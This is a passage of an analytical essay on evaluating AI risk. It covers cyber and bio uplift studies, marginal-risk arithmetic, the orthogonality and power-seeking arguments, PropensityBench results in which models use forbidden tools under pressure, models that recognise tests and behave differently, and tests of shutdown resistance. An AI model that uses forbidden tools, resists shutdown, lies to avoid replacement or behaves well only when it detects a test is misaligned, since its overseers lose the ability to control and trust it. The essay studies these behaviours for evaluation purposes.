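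An outside test suggests that leaving out defenders matters a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws in individual challenges was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for avoiding detection was 52%, against Sol's 51%, and its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. If these results are typical, undefended ranges measure the skills that have improved most but not the ability to avoid detection, which has hardly improved.

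### When the system does the work

AISI tested the models on their own and, as Help Net Security notes, didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. The research organisation RAND has compared people and AI agents on the same hacking challenges. In its earlier study, people had eight hours and used the chatbots of August 2025. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant, and even participants with some background in security almost never solved the harder challenges.

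Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required almost no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

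No new group of novices was given Claude Code, so the claim that novices could now do this is an inference, though a reasonable one because the person using it contributed hardly anything. A chatbot gives advice that a novice must understand and carry out, whereas an agent does the work itself. This removes the problem that limited the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, who did worse with the models than the models could do alone.

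A finding of no significant uplift therefore went out of date within a year. The laboratory trial's result could also go out of date, but an agent that can type commands still can't handle cells. Laboratory robots or clearer visual guidance might help with handling them, and Hong and colleagues say their results don't cover such tools.

### Marginal risk and the defenders' gain

Uplift is the change in a person's chances of success. Marginal risk is the extra risk to society, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) measures against the technologies people already have. An AI system might make someone a hundred times more likely to succeed but add no risk if that person would never try, while a small improvement could add a lot of risk if thousands of criminals use it.

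*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and expert judgement, then estimates how much the models add. For cyber attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the paper's nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

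Suppose 100 attackers each try twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. With AI, 150 attackers each try three times a year, succeed 7% of the time and do $1.2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is then $37.8 million a year, although no factor has risen by more than half. The marginal risk from AI is the difference, $27.8 million a year.

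That calculation assumes that defenders do nothing new. If they use the same AI to find and fix flaws, and attackers then succeed only 3% of the time, the total falls to $16.2 million and the marginal risk to $6.2 million. If attackers succeed 1.5% of the time, the total is $8.1 million, which is less than before anyone had AI. Counting only the attackers' gain could therefore show risk rising when it has fallen.

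Defenders have begun to use AI to find flaws in their own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used advanced AI to find and fix more than 400 flaws in public-sector software. In a separate two-week exercise, AISI found a fault in its own cloud system that would have let intruders impersonate other users. Fixing flaws improves security, but the number fixed doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, since attackers might never have found most of the flaws.

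Timing also affects who gains. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Such models appear to be four to six months behind the leaders, based on AISI's figures, so defenders who get early access to the best models have roughly that long to fix the vulnerabilities they find. Old systems that nobody can update will still be vulnerable afterwards. Defence is likely to be slower in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to test and distribute than a software update.

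Estimates of marginal risk also depend on what a model is compared with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows comparisons with other available models but warns against relying on them alone. If every new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the attack is more than six times as likely to succeed. Comparing the latest model with a world without AI shows the whole increase.

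### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They mainly want to encourage AI that helps people instead of replacing them, but the same approach suits questions about misuse. A trial that gives AI to a random half of its participants directly measures uplift, which is how much the AI improves what people can do, whereas a benchmark measures one factor that contributes to it.

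Such trials are expensive and slow. Hong and colleagues' participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the paper came out six months after the last session. The trial was still too small. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, at the statistical standard the researchers used in planning, it would have needed about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

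Setting tasks at the right difficulty is hard. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, volunteers without AI mostly managed the procedure, which left little room for AI to improve their results. The tasks Hong and colleagues set were too hard instead. Pilot testing helps, but theirs had suggested that the tasks would be easier than they were. Measuring how far people get, as they did with the 22 steps, and not only whether they finish, gives more information from the same number of participants.

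Another problem is that the comparison group may use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines now include AI answers, and that participants can use commercial AI tools at home. Either would make AI look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, and only four people in the internet group reported using AI, all of them occasionally. Participants paid by the hour also may not try as hard as someone determined to cause harm.

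Many earlier studies were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants and a written exercise with 15 teams. None found significant uplift, but with so few people, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

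### Acting on a test score

Developers sometimes restrict a model before anyone has shown that it gives people much uplift. In August 2026, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the early results were strong enough that the company couldn't rule out the highest danger level for hacking in its safety policy. A model can reach that level by, for example, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. This criterion concerns what the model can do by itself, so tests without a human user give direct evidence of whether the model meets it.

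In biology, developers have to infer more about what people could do with a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The comparison of uplift studies lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evidence came from people using the model in a planning exercise, and no one had shown a similar gain in a laboratory.

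The case for acting early depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a restriction would cost $20 million in lost use, and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if the model gives serious uplift and none if it doesn't. The restriction is worth having if the chance of serious uplift is above 2%. A trial as inconclusive as Hong and colleagues' couldn't lower the estimate of that chance below 2%, and a larger one would probably finish after the release, so waiting for proof of uplift would mean accepting the risk in the meantime.

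A test score alone therefore justifies a precaution if the possible harm is severe, the test covers something that attackers find hard to get, and the developer can easily relax the precaution later. For a minor harm, or for knowledge already in textbooks, waiting for evidence of uplift makes more sense. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses benchmark scores as stand-ins for capability and converts them into inputs for a risk model, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. The laboratory trial shows how uncertain that conversion can be, so a score that justifies a precaution may still be a poor basis for estimating harm.

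Low scores can be useful as well. If skilled testers have tried hard to bring out a model's best performance and it still can't answer basic troubleshooting questions, a trial of how much it helps people with those problems would probably waste money. High scores are better used to decide which models need a trial and what restrictions should apply until it is finished. They should count for more when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if the trial later finds serious uplift.

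## Establishing goals and tendencies separately from capability

If nobody is using an AI system to do harm, and the system is competent at its job, any danger has to come from its own goals or tendencies. A test that shows it can break into a network doesn't show whether it would do so unasked. Philosophers have tried to work out what goals very capable systems would be likely to have, and experimenters have begun to measure what existing systems tend to do.

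### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In his best-known example, a machine's only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. More intelligence would make the machine better at getting paperclips, but wouldn't by itself give it a reason to want anything else.

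The thesis counts against two opposite mistakes, Turing's inference that machines would take control because they were cleverer than us and the idea that a superintelligent system would be too wise to hurt anyone. A system that designs better vaccines than any person might aim to cure people, be indifferent to them, or have no goals at all.

But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend it as a possibility and then use it as if it made hostile AI likely. A brilliant surgeon could hate patients, but few do, because of who chooses to train as a surgeon and how hospitals select them. Developers also train AI systems to behave in particular ways, so intelligence and goals may be correlated in the systems they build, even if nothing about intelligence requires it.

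Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that AI may reach superintelligent levels at which people lose control, requires general intelligence. The second, the orthogonality thesis, holds in their view only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. A generally intelligent system could presumably ask whether its goal, such as making paperclips, is worthwhile. If no single kind of intelligence makes both premises true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They also state that conclusion modestly. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the forum post that introduced their paper, says only that a superintelligent system might have a goal at odds with human existence.

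One reply is that a machine can think about its goal without giving it up. To decide whether paperclips are worth making, it needs a standard of worth, and its only standard is paperclips. People sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it because they have other values to judge it by. Even then, they may understand an argument without acting on it, just as someone can get full marks in an ethics exam and still commit fraud.

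Another reply is that people could lose control to a system with only instrumental intelligence. Planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering are all skills for achieving goals, and a system could be very good at them without ever questioning its own goals. Müller and Cannon deny that such skills would be enough for the kind of superintelligence the first premise describes. This reply still seems stronger than the first, because it doesn't depend on how a machine would reflect. But anyone who uses the argument this way has to say which abilities would let a system escape control, instead of relying on the word "superintelligent".

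### Why different goals might favour the same means

Orthogonality leaves a system's goals open, so the argument needs another step to get from capability to danger. That step is usually instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. These usually include staying switched on, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring money, information and computing power. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. If the claim is right, we can predict, without knowing a capable system's final goals, that it will seek resources and resist shutdown.

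Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together.

1. Goal Realization: certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

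The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, but most defences support only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a similar point about countries. A state may want power without wanting to destroy every competing state, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

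*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that even the first claim requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The paper considers accounts based on raising the goal's probability and on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither kind supports a dangerous form of convergence.

### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. Thorstad examines a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of 99 others. If each of the 100 states is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will prefer to shut down only 1% of the time. The actual theorem shows, without assuming particular odds, that among all the ways of swapping the rewards among the states, at least as many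 favour the option with more possibilities as favour the other.

Thorstad's best objection is to add Dreamland, a place an agent can enter but never leave, with 900 harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. By the same reasoning, the agent now has a 90% chance of preferring Dreamland. If the reasoning is sound, developers can make the agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if the agent would realise that 900 ways of counting sheep are much the same, counting states was never a good way to predict what it would do.

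He also doubts that we can learn much about the goals an agent will have by counting the possible bad ones. Someone who sees an old lady waiting to cross the road could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but an ordinary person doesn't have a 75% chance of committing one. Training has a large effect on what AI systems do, much as upbringing does on what people want.

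Thorstad's objections work well against an argument from ignorance, but training won't necessarily favour harmless goals. A system rewarded for finishing long tasks gets no reward if someone switches it off halfway, so training might teach it to avoid interruption. That would be a better reason to expect shutdown resistance than counting goals, because researchers could test it on systems trained in different ways. The prediction would also be narrower, covering particular kinds of training instead of nearly all intelligent agents.

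### What random goals do imply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its basic desires were selected at random. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires unchanged, and choosing options that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. Drawing on Gallow's work, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

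The claim that rational agents protect their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about what agents will do. An agent deciding whether to let someone change its goal still has that goal, and can foresee that the change would make achieving it less likely.

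Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. His agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences ruled out except indifference between all outcomes. The agent is also certain that its preferences won't change.

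Tarsney proves that when such an agent chooses between two positions, and the first lets it do everything the second does and more, it is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also increases the agent's influence over outcomes in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Staying switched on fits this description quite well, because an agent that stays on can still choose to do nothing. Money and computing power fit it less exactly, since they help with many goals but perhaps not all.

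The prediction can fail when a choice gives the agent some options and removes others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving each of the others with a probability of one in six. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one is certain to get what it wants in A, but gets it only five times in six in B. An agent that is happy with just one outcome gets it a third of the time in A and half the time in B. The agent's choice of position therefore depends on what it wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

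An important exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome almost at will. Nearly any expected-utility maximiser would find that position attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to get it. The prediction is much weaker in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and trying to gain power is risky. Capability therefore matters to this argument mostly because it changes which opportunities a system has.

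An agent can also gain power without taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings and would agree to any suggestion, so each has complete power over the pizza and nobody loses by it. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Neither Gallow nor Tarsney shows that real AI systems have random goals, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued for this. Their results are a good reason to test whether systems resist shutdown and gather resources, but they can't replace those tests.

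### Whether capable systems will maximise anything

These proofs are about agents that act consistently on one set of preferences. Grace doubts that this describes the systems people will build. Always choosing the best action takes more computation than any physical system has, so real systems can only approximate it. She calls systems that push towards a goal without fully maximising anything "pseudo-agents", and thinks they could be useful without resembling Bostrom's paperclip machine.

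Grace imagines a household robot made from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of tidying, or to improve itself to tidy better. By contrast, a thermostat that became much more goal-directed might renovate the house, pay for research into heating, or build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

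Companies have economic reasons to want AI systems that are only somewhat goal-directed. A company can give a goal-directed system an objective and leave it to work out the steps, which saves paying a person to do so. But if strongly goal-directed systems often have damaging side effects, customers will prefer less goal-directed ones. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace adds that customers' preferences would still allow more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the damage would fall on people who aren't customers.

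Another argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to correct them, and so will come to behave more like a maximiser. Grace gives an example of how a correction could fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. To fix the inconsistency, it decides to value oranges and pears equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She expects most corrections to work better than this, but points out that nobody has measured how strong the pressure to correct preferences is or how much goal-directedness a catastrophe would require.

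Part of her 2022 essay is out of date. In one of its scenarios, most customers wanted systems that turned one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies now use agents that work on a research or programming task for hours, and reinforcement learning directly rewards them for completing it. This strengthens the economic and training reasons to expect goal-directed behaviour. But a system may pursue a task very effectively without having any goal that lasts beyond it.

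Training can also produce a goal that its designers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such simple agents are a poor guide to language models, which can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o could give the right answer, but testing how a model would act requires giving it a task to carry out.

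### A response curve for tendencies

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes a way to measure propensities on a numerical scale. More ability never makes a task harder, so the chance of success rises with ability. But a propensity can cause failure by being either too strong or too weak. Suppose a system has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A system that is too cautious will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

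The chance of choosing correctly is therefore highest within a band, and falls on both sides of it. The formula is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and a is how steeply the curve rises and falls. The value of a is set so that the curve reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Removing the upper limit leaves the standard curve for a capability.

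For the question about money, the paper sets the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. When the basic steepness is 1, the paper's adjustment gives a steepness of 1.65 for a band of this width. With that steepness, the two curves are as follows.

| Level of the ability or tendency | Success on a capability curve with its midpoint at −3 | Success on the propensity curve |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16% | 17% |
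| −3 | 50% | 54% |
| −1 | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | Over 99% | 54% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 17% |

The researchers measured twelve language models on four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond what the model knows. They used easy questions so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Without special instructions, Llama 3.2 strongly favoured risks, scoring −2.79 for risk aversion, while Llama 3.3 was somewhat cautious, scoring 0.78.

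The paper reports that systems with similar abilities can differ in their tendencies, and that this leads to predictable differences in their results. The clearest evidence comes from giving the same model different instructions. Telling it to be reckless or cautious changes its choices without changing what it has learned. For most models and tendencies, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9. This is good evidence that tendency can vary while ability stays the same, but weaker evidence about how much two separately trained models of equal ability will differ.

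Measuring tendencies also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. The researchers measured the improvement with AUROC, the chance that a prediction method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks the method hadn't seen, adding tendencies to abilities raised AUROC by 1.9 percentage points. On familiar benchmarks, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. But these benchmarks included law-school and civil-service exam questions, where a tendency to take risks probably matters little. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more when agents work on long tasks, but they haven't tested this yet.

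### Choosing the forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more dangerous choices. Each of its 979 scenarios gives a model a job and two simulated tools that could finish it. One tool is safe, and the other uses a dangerous ability in hacking, biology, chemistry or self-replication. The instructions forbid using the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would cause. Because the tools are simulated, a model can choose to use an ability it doesn't have.

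The safe tool always fails, and the error message says the model isn't at fault. The model then gets up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Researchers ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the model, for a total of 5,874 tests. The score is the percentage of tests in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point.

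| Model | Before any pressure | After up to 12 messages | The same, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

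Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar scores before any pressure, but ended up at 12%, 46% and 78% respectively. A short test without pressure would have missed almost all of that difference. These models are now old, so the figures are more useful for learning how to test models than for judging current ones.

The last column shows the effect of renaming a tool. In one case, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The tool did the same thing and the instructions gave the same warning, but the models used it more often under the new name, so their good behaviour had depended partly on the alarming wording.

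When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool, but they used it in nearly half of the tests. This is a problem for Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because a model's correct moral answer may be weak evidence of what it will do when the permitted method keeps failing. The tests don't show that the models wanted to cause harm, and the models most often justified the forbidden tool as necessary to finish the job.

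Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They found a correlation of about 0.10, though their text and chart are inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe. Either way, the ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in the scores, so a high capability rating didn't predict safe or unsafe behaviour in this group. But with only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the result doesn't show that capability and safety are unrelated.

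### Chimpanzees, anecdotes and missing controls

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language, which peaked in the 1970s. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a system's developers or users didn't intend. Summerfield and colleagues think both fields have relied too much on anecdotes, used too few controls, and described behaviour in terms of intentions before ruling out simpler explanations.

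In the most famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. Nim Chimpsky's signing also looked less impressive after the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who led the project, studied the videotapes and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

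To interpret a transcript in which an AI system lies to avoid being replaced, readers need to know how many other runs the researchers did and whether the instructions told the system to succeed at any cost. They also need a control. If a model makes false statements in 12% of runs when someone threatens to replace it and in 11% of runs with no threat, the false statements are weak evidence of self-preservation. Words such as "wants" and "pretends" can make such gaps in the evidence hard to notice.

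Newer experiments address some of this criticism. Sehwag and colleagues report rates over thousands of tests, not a few transcripts, and ran the whole evaluation three times. They measured each model before applying pressure, and changed the tool's name while keeping everything else the same. Their description of models "harboring latent inclinations toward misuse" is less careful than their methods, but the meaning of the rates doesn't depend on it.

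The comparison of scores before and after pressure still lacks a control. A model has one round in which to use the forbidden tool at the start of a test, and has had as many as thirteen by the end. If pressure had no effect and GPT-4o's average chance of using the tool stayed at its initial 4.7% in each round, its final score could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³, or 47%. Its actual score was 46%. Gemini 2.0 Flash could have reached only 39% in this way, but it scored 78%, so extra opportunities alone can't explain its result. The cause might still be the repeated failure of the safe tool rather than the urgent messages. Sending some models twelve neutral reminders instead of urgent messages would separate these two explanations.

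### When systems recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The software had no intentions of its own, but the test results still didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road. AI testers face a similar problem, because a system may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

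Models become more likely to recognise a test as they improve. They learn from text that includes descriptions of earlier tests, and the better they are at noticing patterns, the more easily they can spot an invented company or an improbable series of events. For example, it would be unusual in a real workplace for a safe tool never to work and for a dozen urgent messages to follow from increasingly senior managers. One of the six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench is called "evaluation awareness", but the term refers to telling the model that nobody is checking its actions closely, not to measuring whether it recognises a test.

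Suppose a system takes a forbidden shortcut 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise. It never mistakes ordinary use for a test, so its rate there is 20%. The table shows what testers would measure.

| Tests the system recognises | Rate that testers measure |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half | 10.5% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 1.2% |

A developer could see the measured rate fall from 10.5% to 1.2% between two models and conclude that the new one was much safer, although both behaved the same in ordinary use. Recognising a test can also make a system look worse than it is. If a scenario reads like a story about a rogue AI, a model may continue the story by acting in ways it wouldn't on a real job.

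Testers can check whether a system behaves differently because it recognises a test. They can make scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on real work, and see whether the result changes when they tell the system that it is or isn't being tested. They can also monitor ordinary use, which has no invented scenario to recognise. None of these methods is complete. The rarest and most harmful behaviour is the hardest to observe in ordinary use, and nobody would want to wait for it to happen. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence when the system is good at spotting them.

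### Evidence for a stable goal

Different goals can lead an agent to take the same forbidden action. An agent that disables the program about to shut it down may have a goal of staying on, or it may only be trying to finish its task. Testers can distinguish the two by changing the situation so that each goal would lead to a different action.

| Situation | If the goal is to stay on | If the goal is to finish the task |
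|---|---|---|
| Shutdown will come halfway through the task | It resists | It resists |
| Shutdown will come after the task is finished | It resists | It doesn't resist |
| Shutdown will come halfway, but another system will finish the task | It resists | It doesn't resist |
| Switching itself off is the quickest way to finish the task | It avoids switching off | It switches itself off |

If the agent resists in 30% of runs in the first situation and 2% in the others, it is probably trying to finish its task. If it resists in about 30% of runs in the first three and won't switch itself off in the fourth, a goal of staying on is much more plausible. The rates matter more than any single transcript, so the test should include enough runs to distinguish 2% from 30%.

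The pattern also has to persist through changes that are irrelevant to the supposed goal, such as rewording the instructions, renaming the tools or using a different harness. Many of the models in PropensityBench would struggle to meet this condition, because renaming a tool changed their behaviour so much. Explicit instructions against the behaviour are a harder test. If one sentence telling the agent to accept shutdown ends its resistance, the behaviour depends more on the prompt, and the people who write it, than on any lasting goal. Resistance that continues despite clear instructions is stronger evidence that the goal belongs to the system.

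Grace's tidying robot suggests testing an agent by blocking its usual route, too. A system that runs on fixed responses will stop or repeat itself, while a goal-directed one will look for other routes, including some it never used in training. A goal-directed system should also be willing to give something up for its goal, for example by doing worse on its assigned task to keep running. Incidents such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face can show agents finding routes that no tester planned, but investigators can't rerun them with one detail changed.

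These tests can't prove that a system has a goal in the sense that a person does, but people can decide how to supervise it without that proof. If an agent resists shutdown only to finish its work, they can stop it by first giving the work to another system. If it resists in every situation, they need an off switch that it can't reach.

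## Establishing autonomy and access

The harm a system's abilities and tendencies could do depends on its autonomy and access. The people who deploy it can change either one without changing the model or its test scores, so judging a claim about danger requires knowing how they set the system up.

### Two ways to grade a system

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on performance and generality, and grades autonomy on a separate scale. A system is either narrow or general. Its performance can range from emerging (about as good as an unskilled person) through competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (90th) and exceptional (99th) to superhuman (better than everyone).

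A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the six autonomy levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and a fully autonomous agent. Higher performance makes more of these roles possible, but people still choose which role to give the system.

Morris and colleagues deliberately ignore deployment when they rate a system, because legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use. That makes sense for a scale of ability, but it also means that a system could reach the top level without being connected to anything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits their framework with stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but notes that it has no set procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks.

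*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general. Goal complexity is how well an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them against one another, so it measures ability, not a tendency to pursue goals. Efficacy is how much the agent can perceive and change in its surroundings, which makes it the closest of the four to access.

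Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy with a grid that amounts to adding two numbers, one for an agent's impact and one for its environment. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact score 1, 2 and 3. Simulated, "mediated" and physical environments add 0, 1 and 2. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. A robot with few available actions therefore scores 3 (1 + 2), the same as an adviser with a substantial influence on people's decisions (2 + 1). An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. They offer these scores as rough guides and say that the weights may need to change for particular uses.

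The table places three systems on both frameworks. The chess engine's last four scores are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, a Go program that, like the chess engine, can act only on its board.

| System | Performance and generality | Usual role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Superhuman, narrow | Tool | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
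| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | Emerging, general | Consultant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | Emerging, general | Collaborator | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Both language models are long out of date, and a current coding agent would probably score higher. But the table still shows that the best-performing system has the lowest efficacy. The engine also has as much autonomy as the coding agent. If a website let it play strangers all night without supervision, it would be an agent on the first scale but no more dangerous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score Waymo's self-driving car, which is less general than the chatbot but gets 4 for efficacy because it drives among people.

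None of the three columns in their grid fits an agent that works almost entirely through other software, as most current agents do. A coding agent that deletes a company's customer records needs no human intermediary, so its environment isn't mediated, but it doesn't handle physical objects either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, gets a 3 because it worked mostly through people and could also act directly through other software.

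The two frameworks also leave some doubt about what autonomy is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without outside direction, which mixes what an agent can do with what people let it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision. Its five levels are based on the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, and it describes one agent at all five levels with the same model, tools and environment. This definition is more useful for judging a deployment, because a developer can quickly move an agent from one level to another.

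### Describing a deployment

A useful description of an agent's autonomy and access covers its tools, permissions and networks, who approves its actions, how long it runs, how many copies run, and how people log and reverse what it does. The table describes two ways an imaginary company might use the same coding model.

| Question | Daytime helper | Overnight maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools does it have? | It reads code and suggests changes | It edits and runs code |
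| What may it do with them? | It can't publish anything | It can publish changes and delete files |
| Which networks can it reach? | Only the company's code store | The company network and the internet |
| Who approves what? | A programmer approves every change | Nobody approves routine changes |
| How long does it run? | A few minutes | Eight hours |
| How many copies run? | One | Fifty |
| Where is the log? | On a server it can't reach | On a machine it can edit |
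| How can people reverse its actions? | They reject the suggestion | They restore last night's backup, but can't recall messages it sent |

The model's benchmark scores are the same in both columns, so the scores can't show which deployment needs more protection.

Some of the answers need checking. A network's design shows what its owners meant an agent to reach, but the agent may be able to reach more. An approval step may also be weaker than it sounds. A supervisor who has to approve 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and will probably start approving them without reading.

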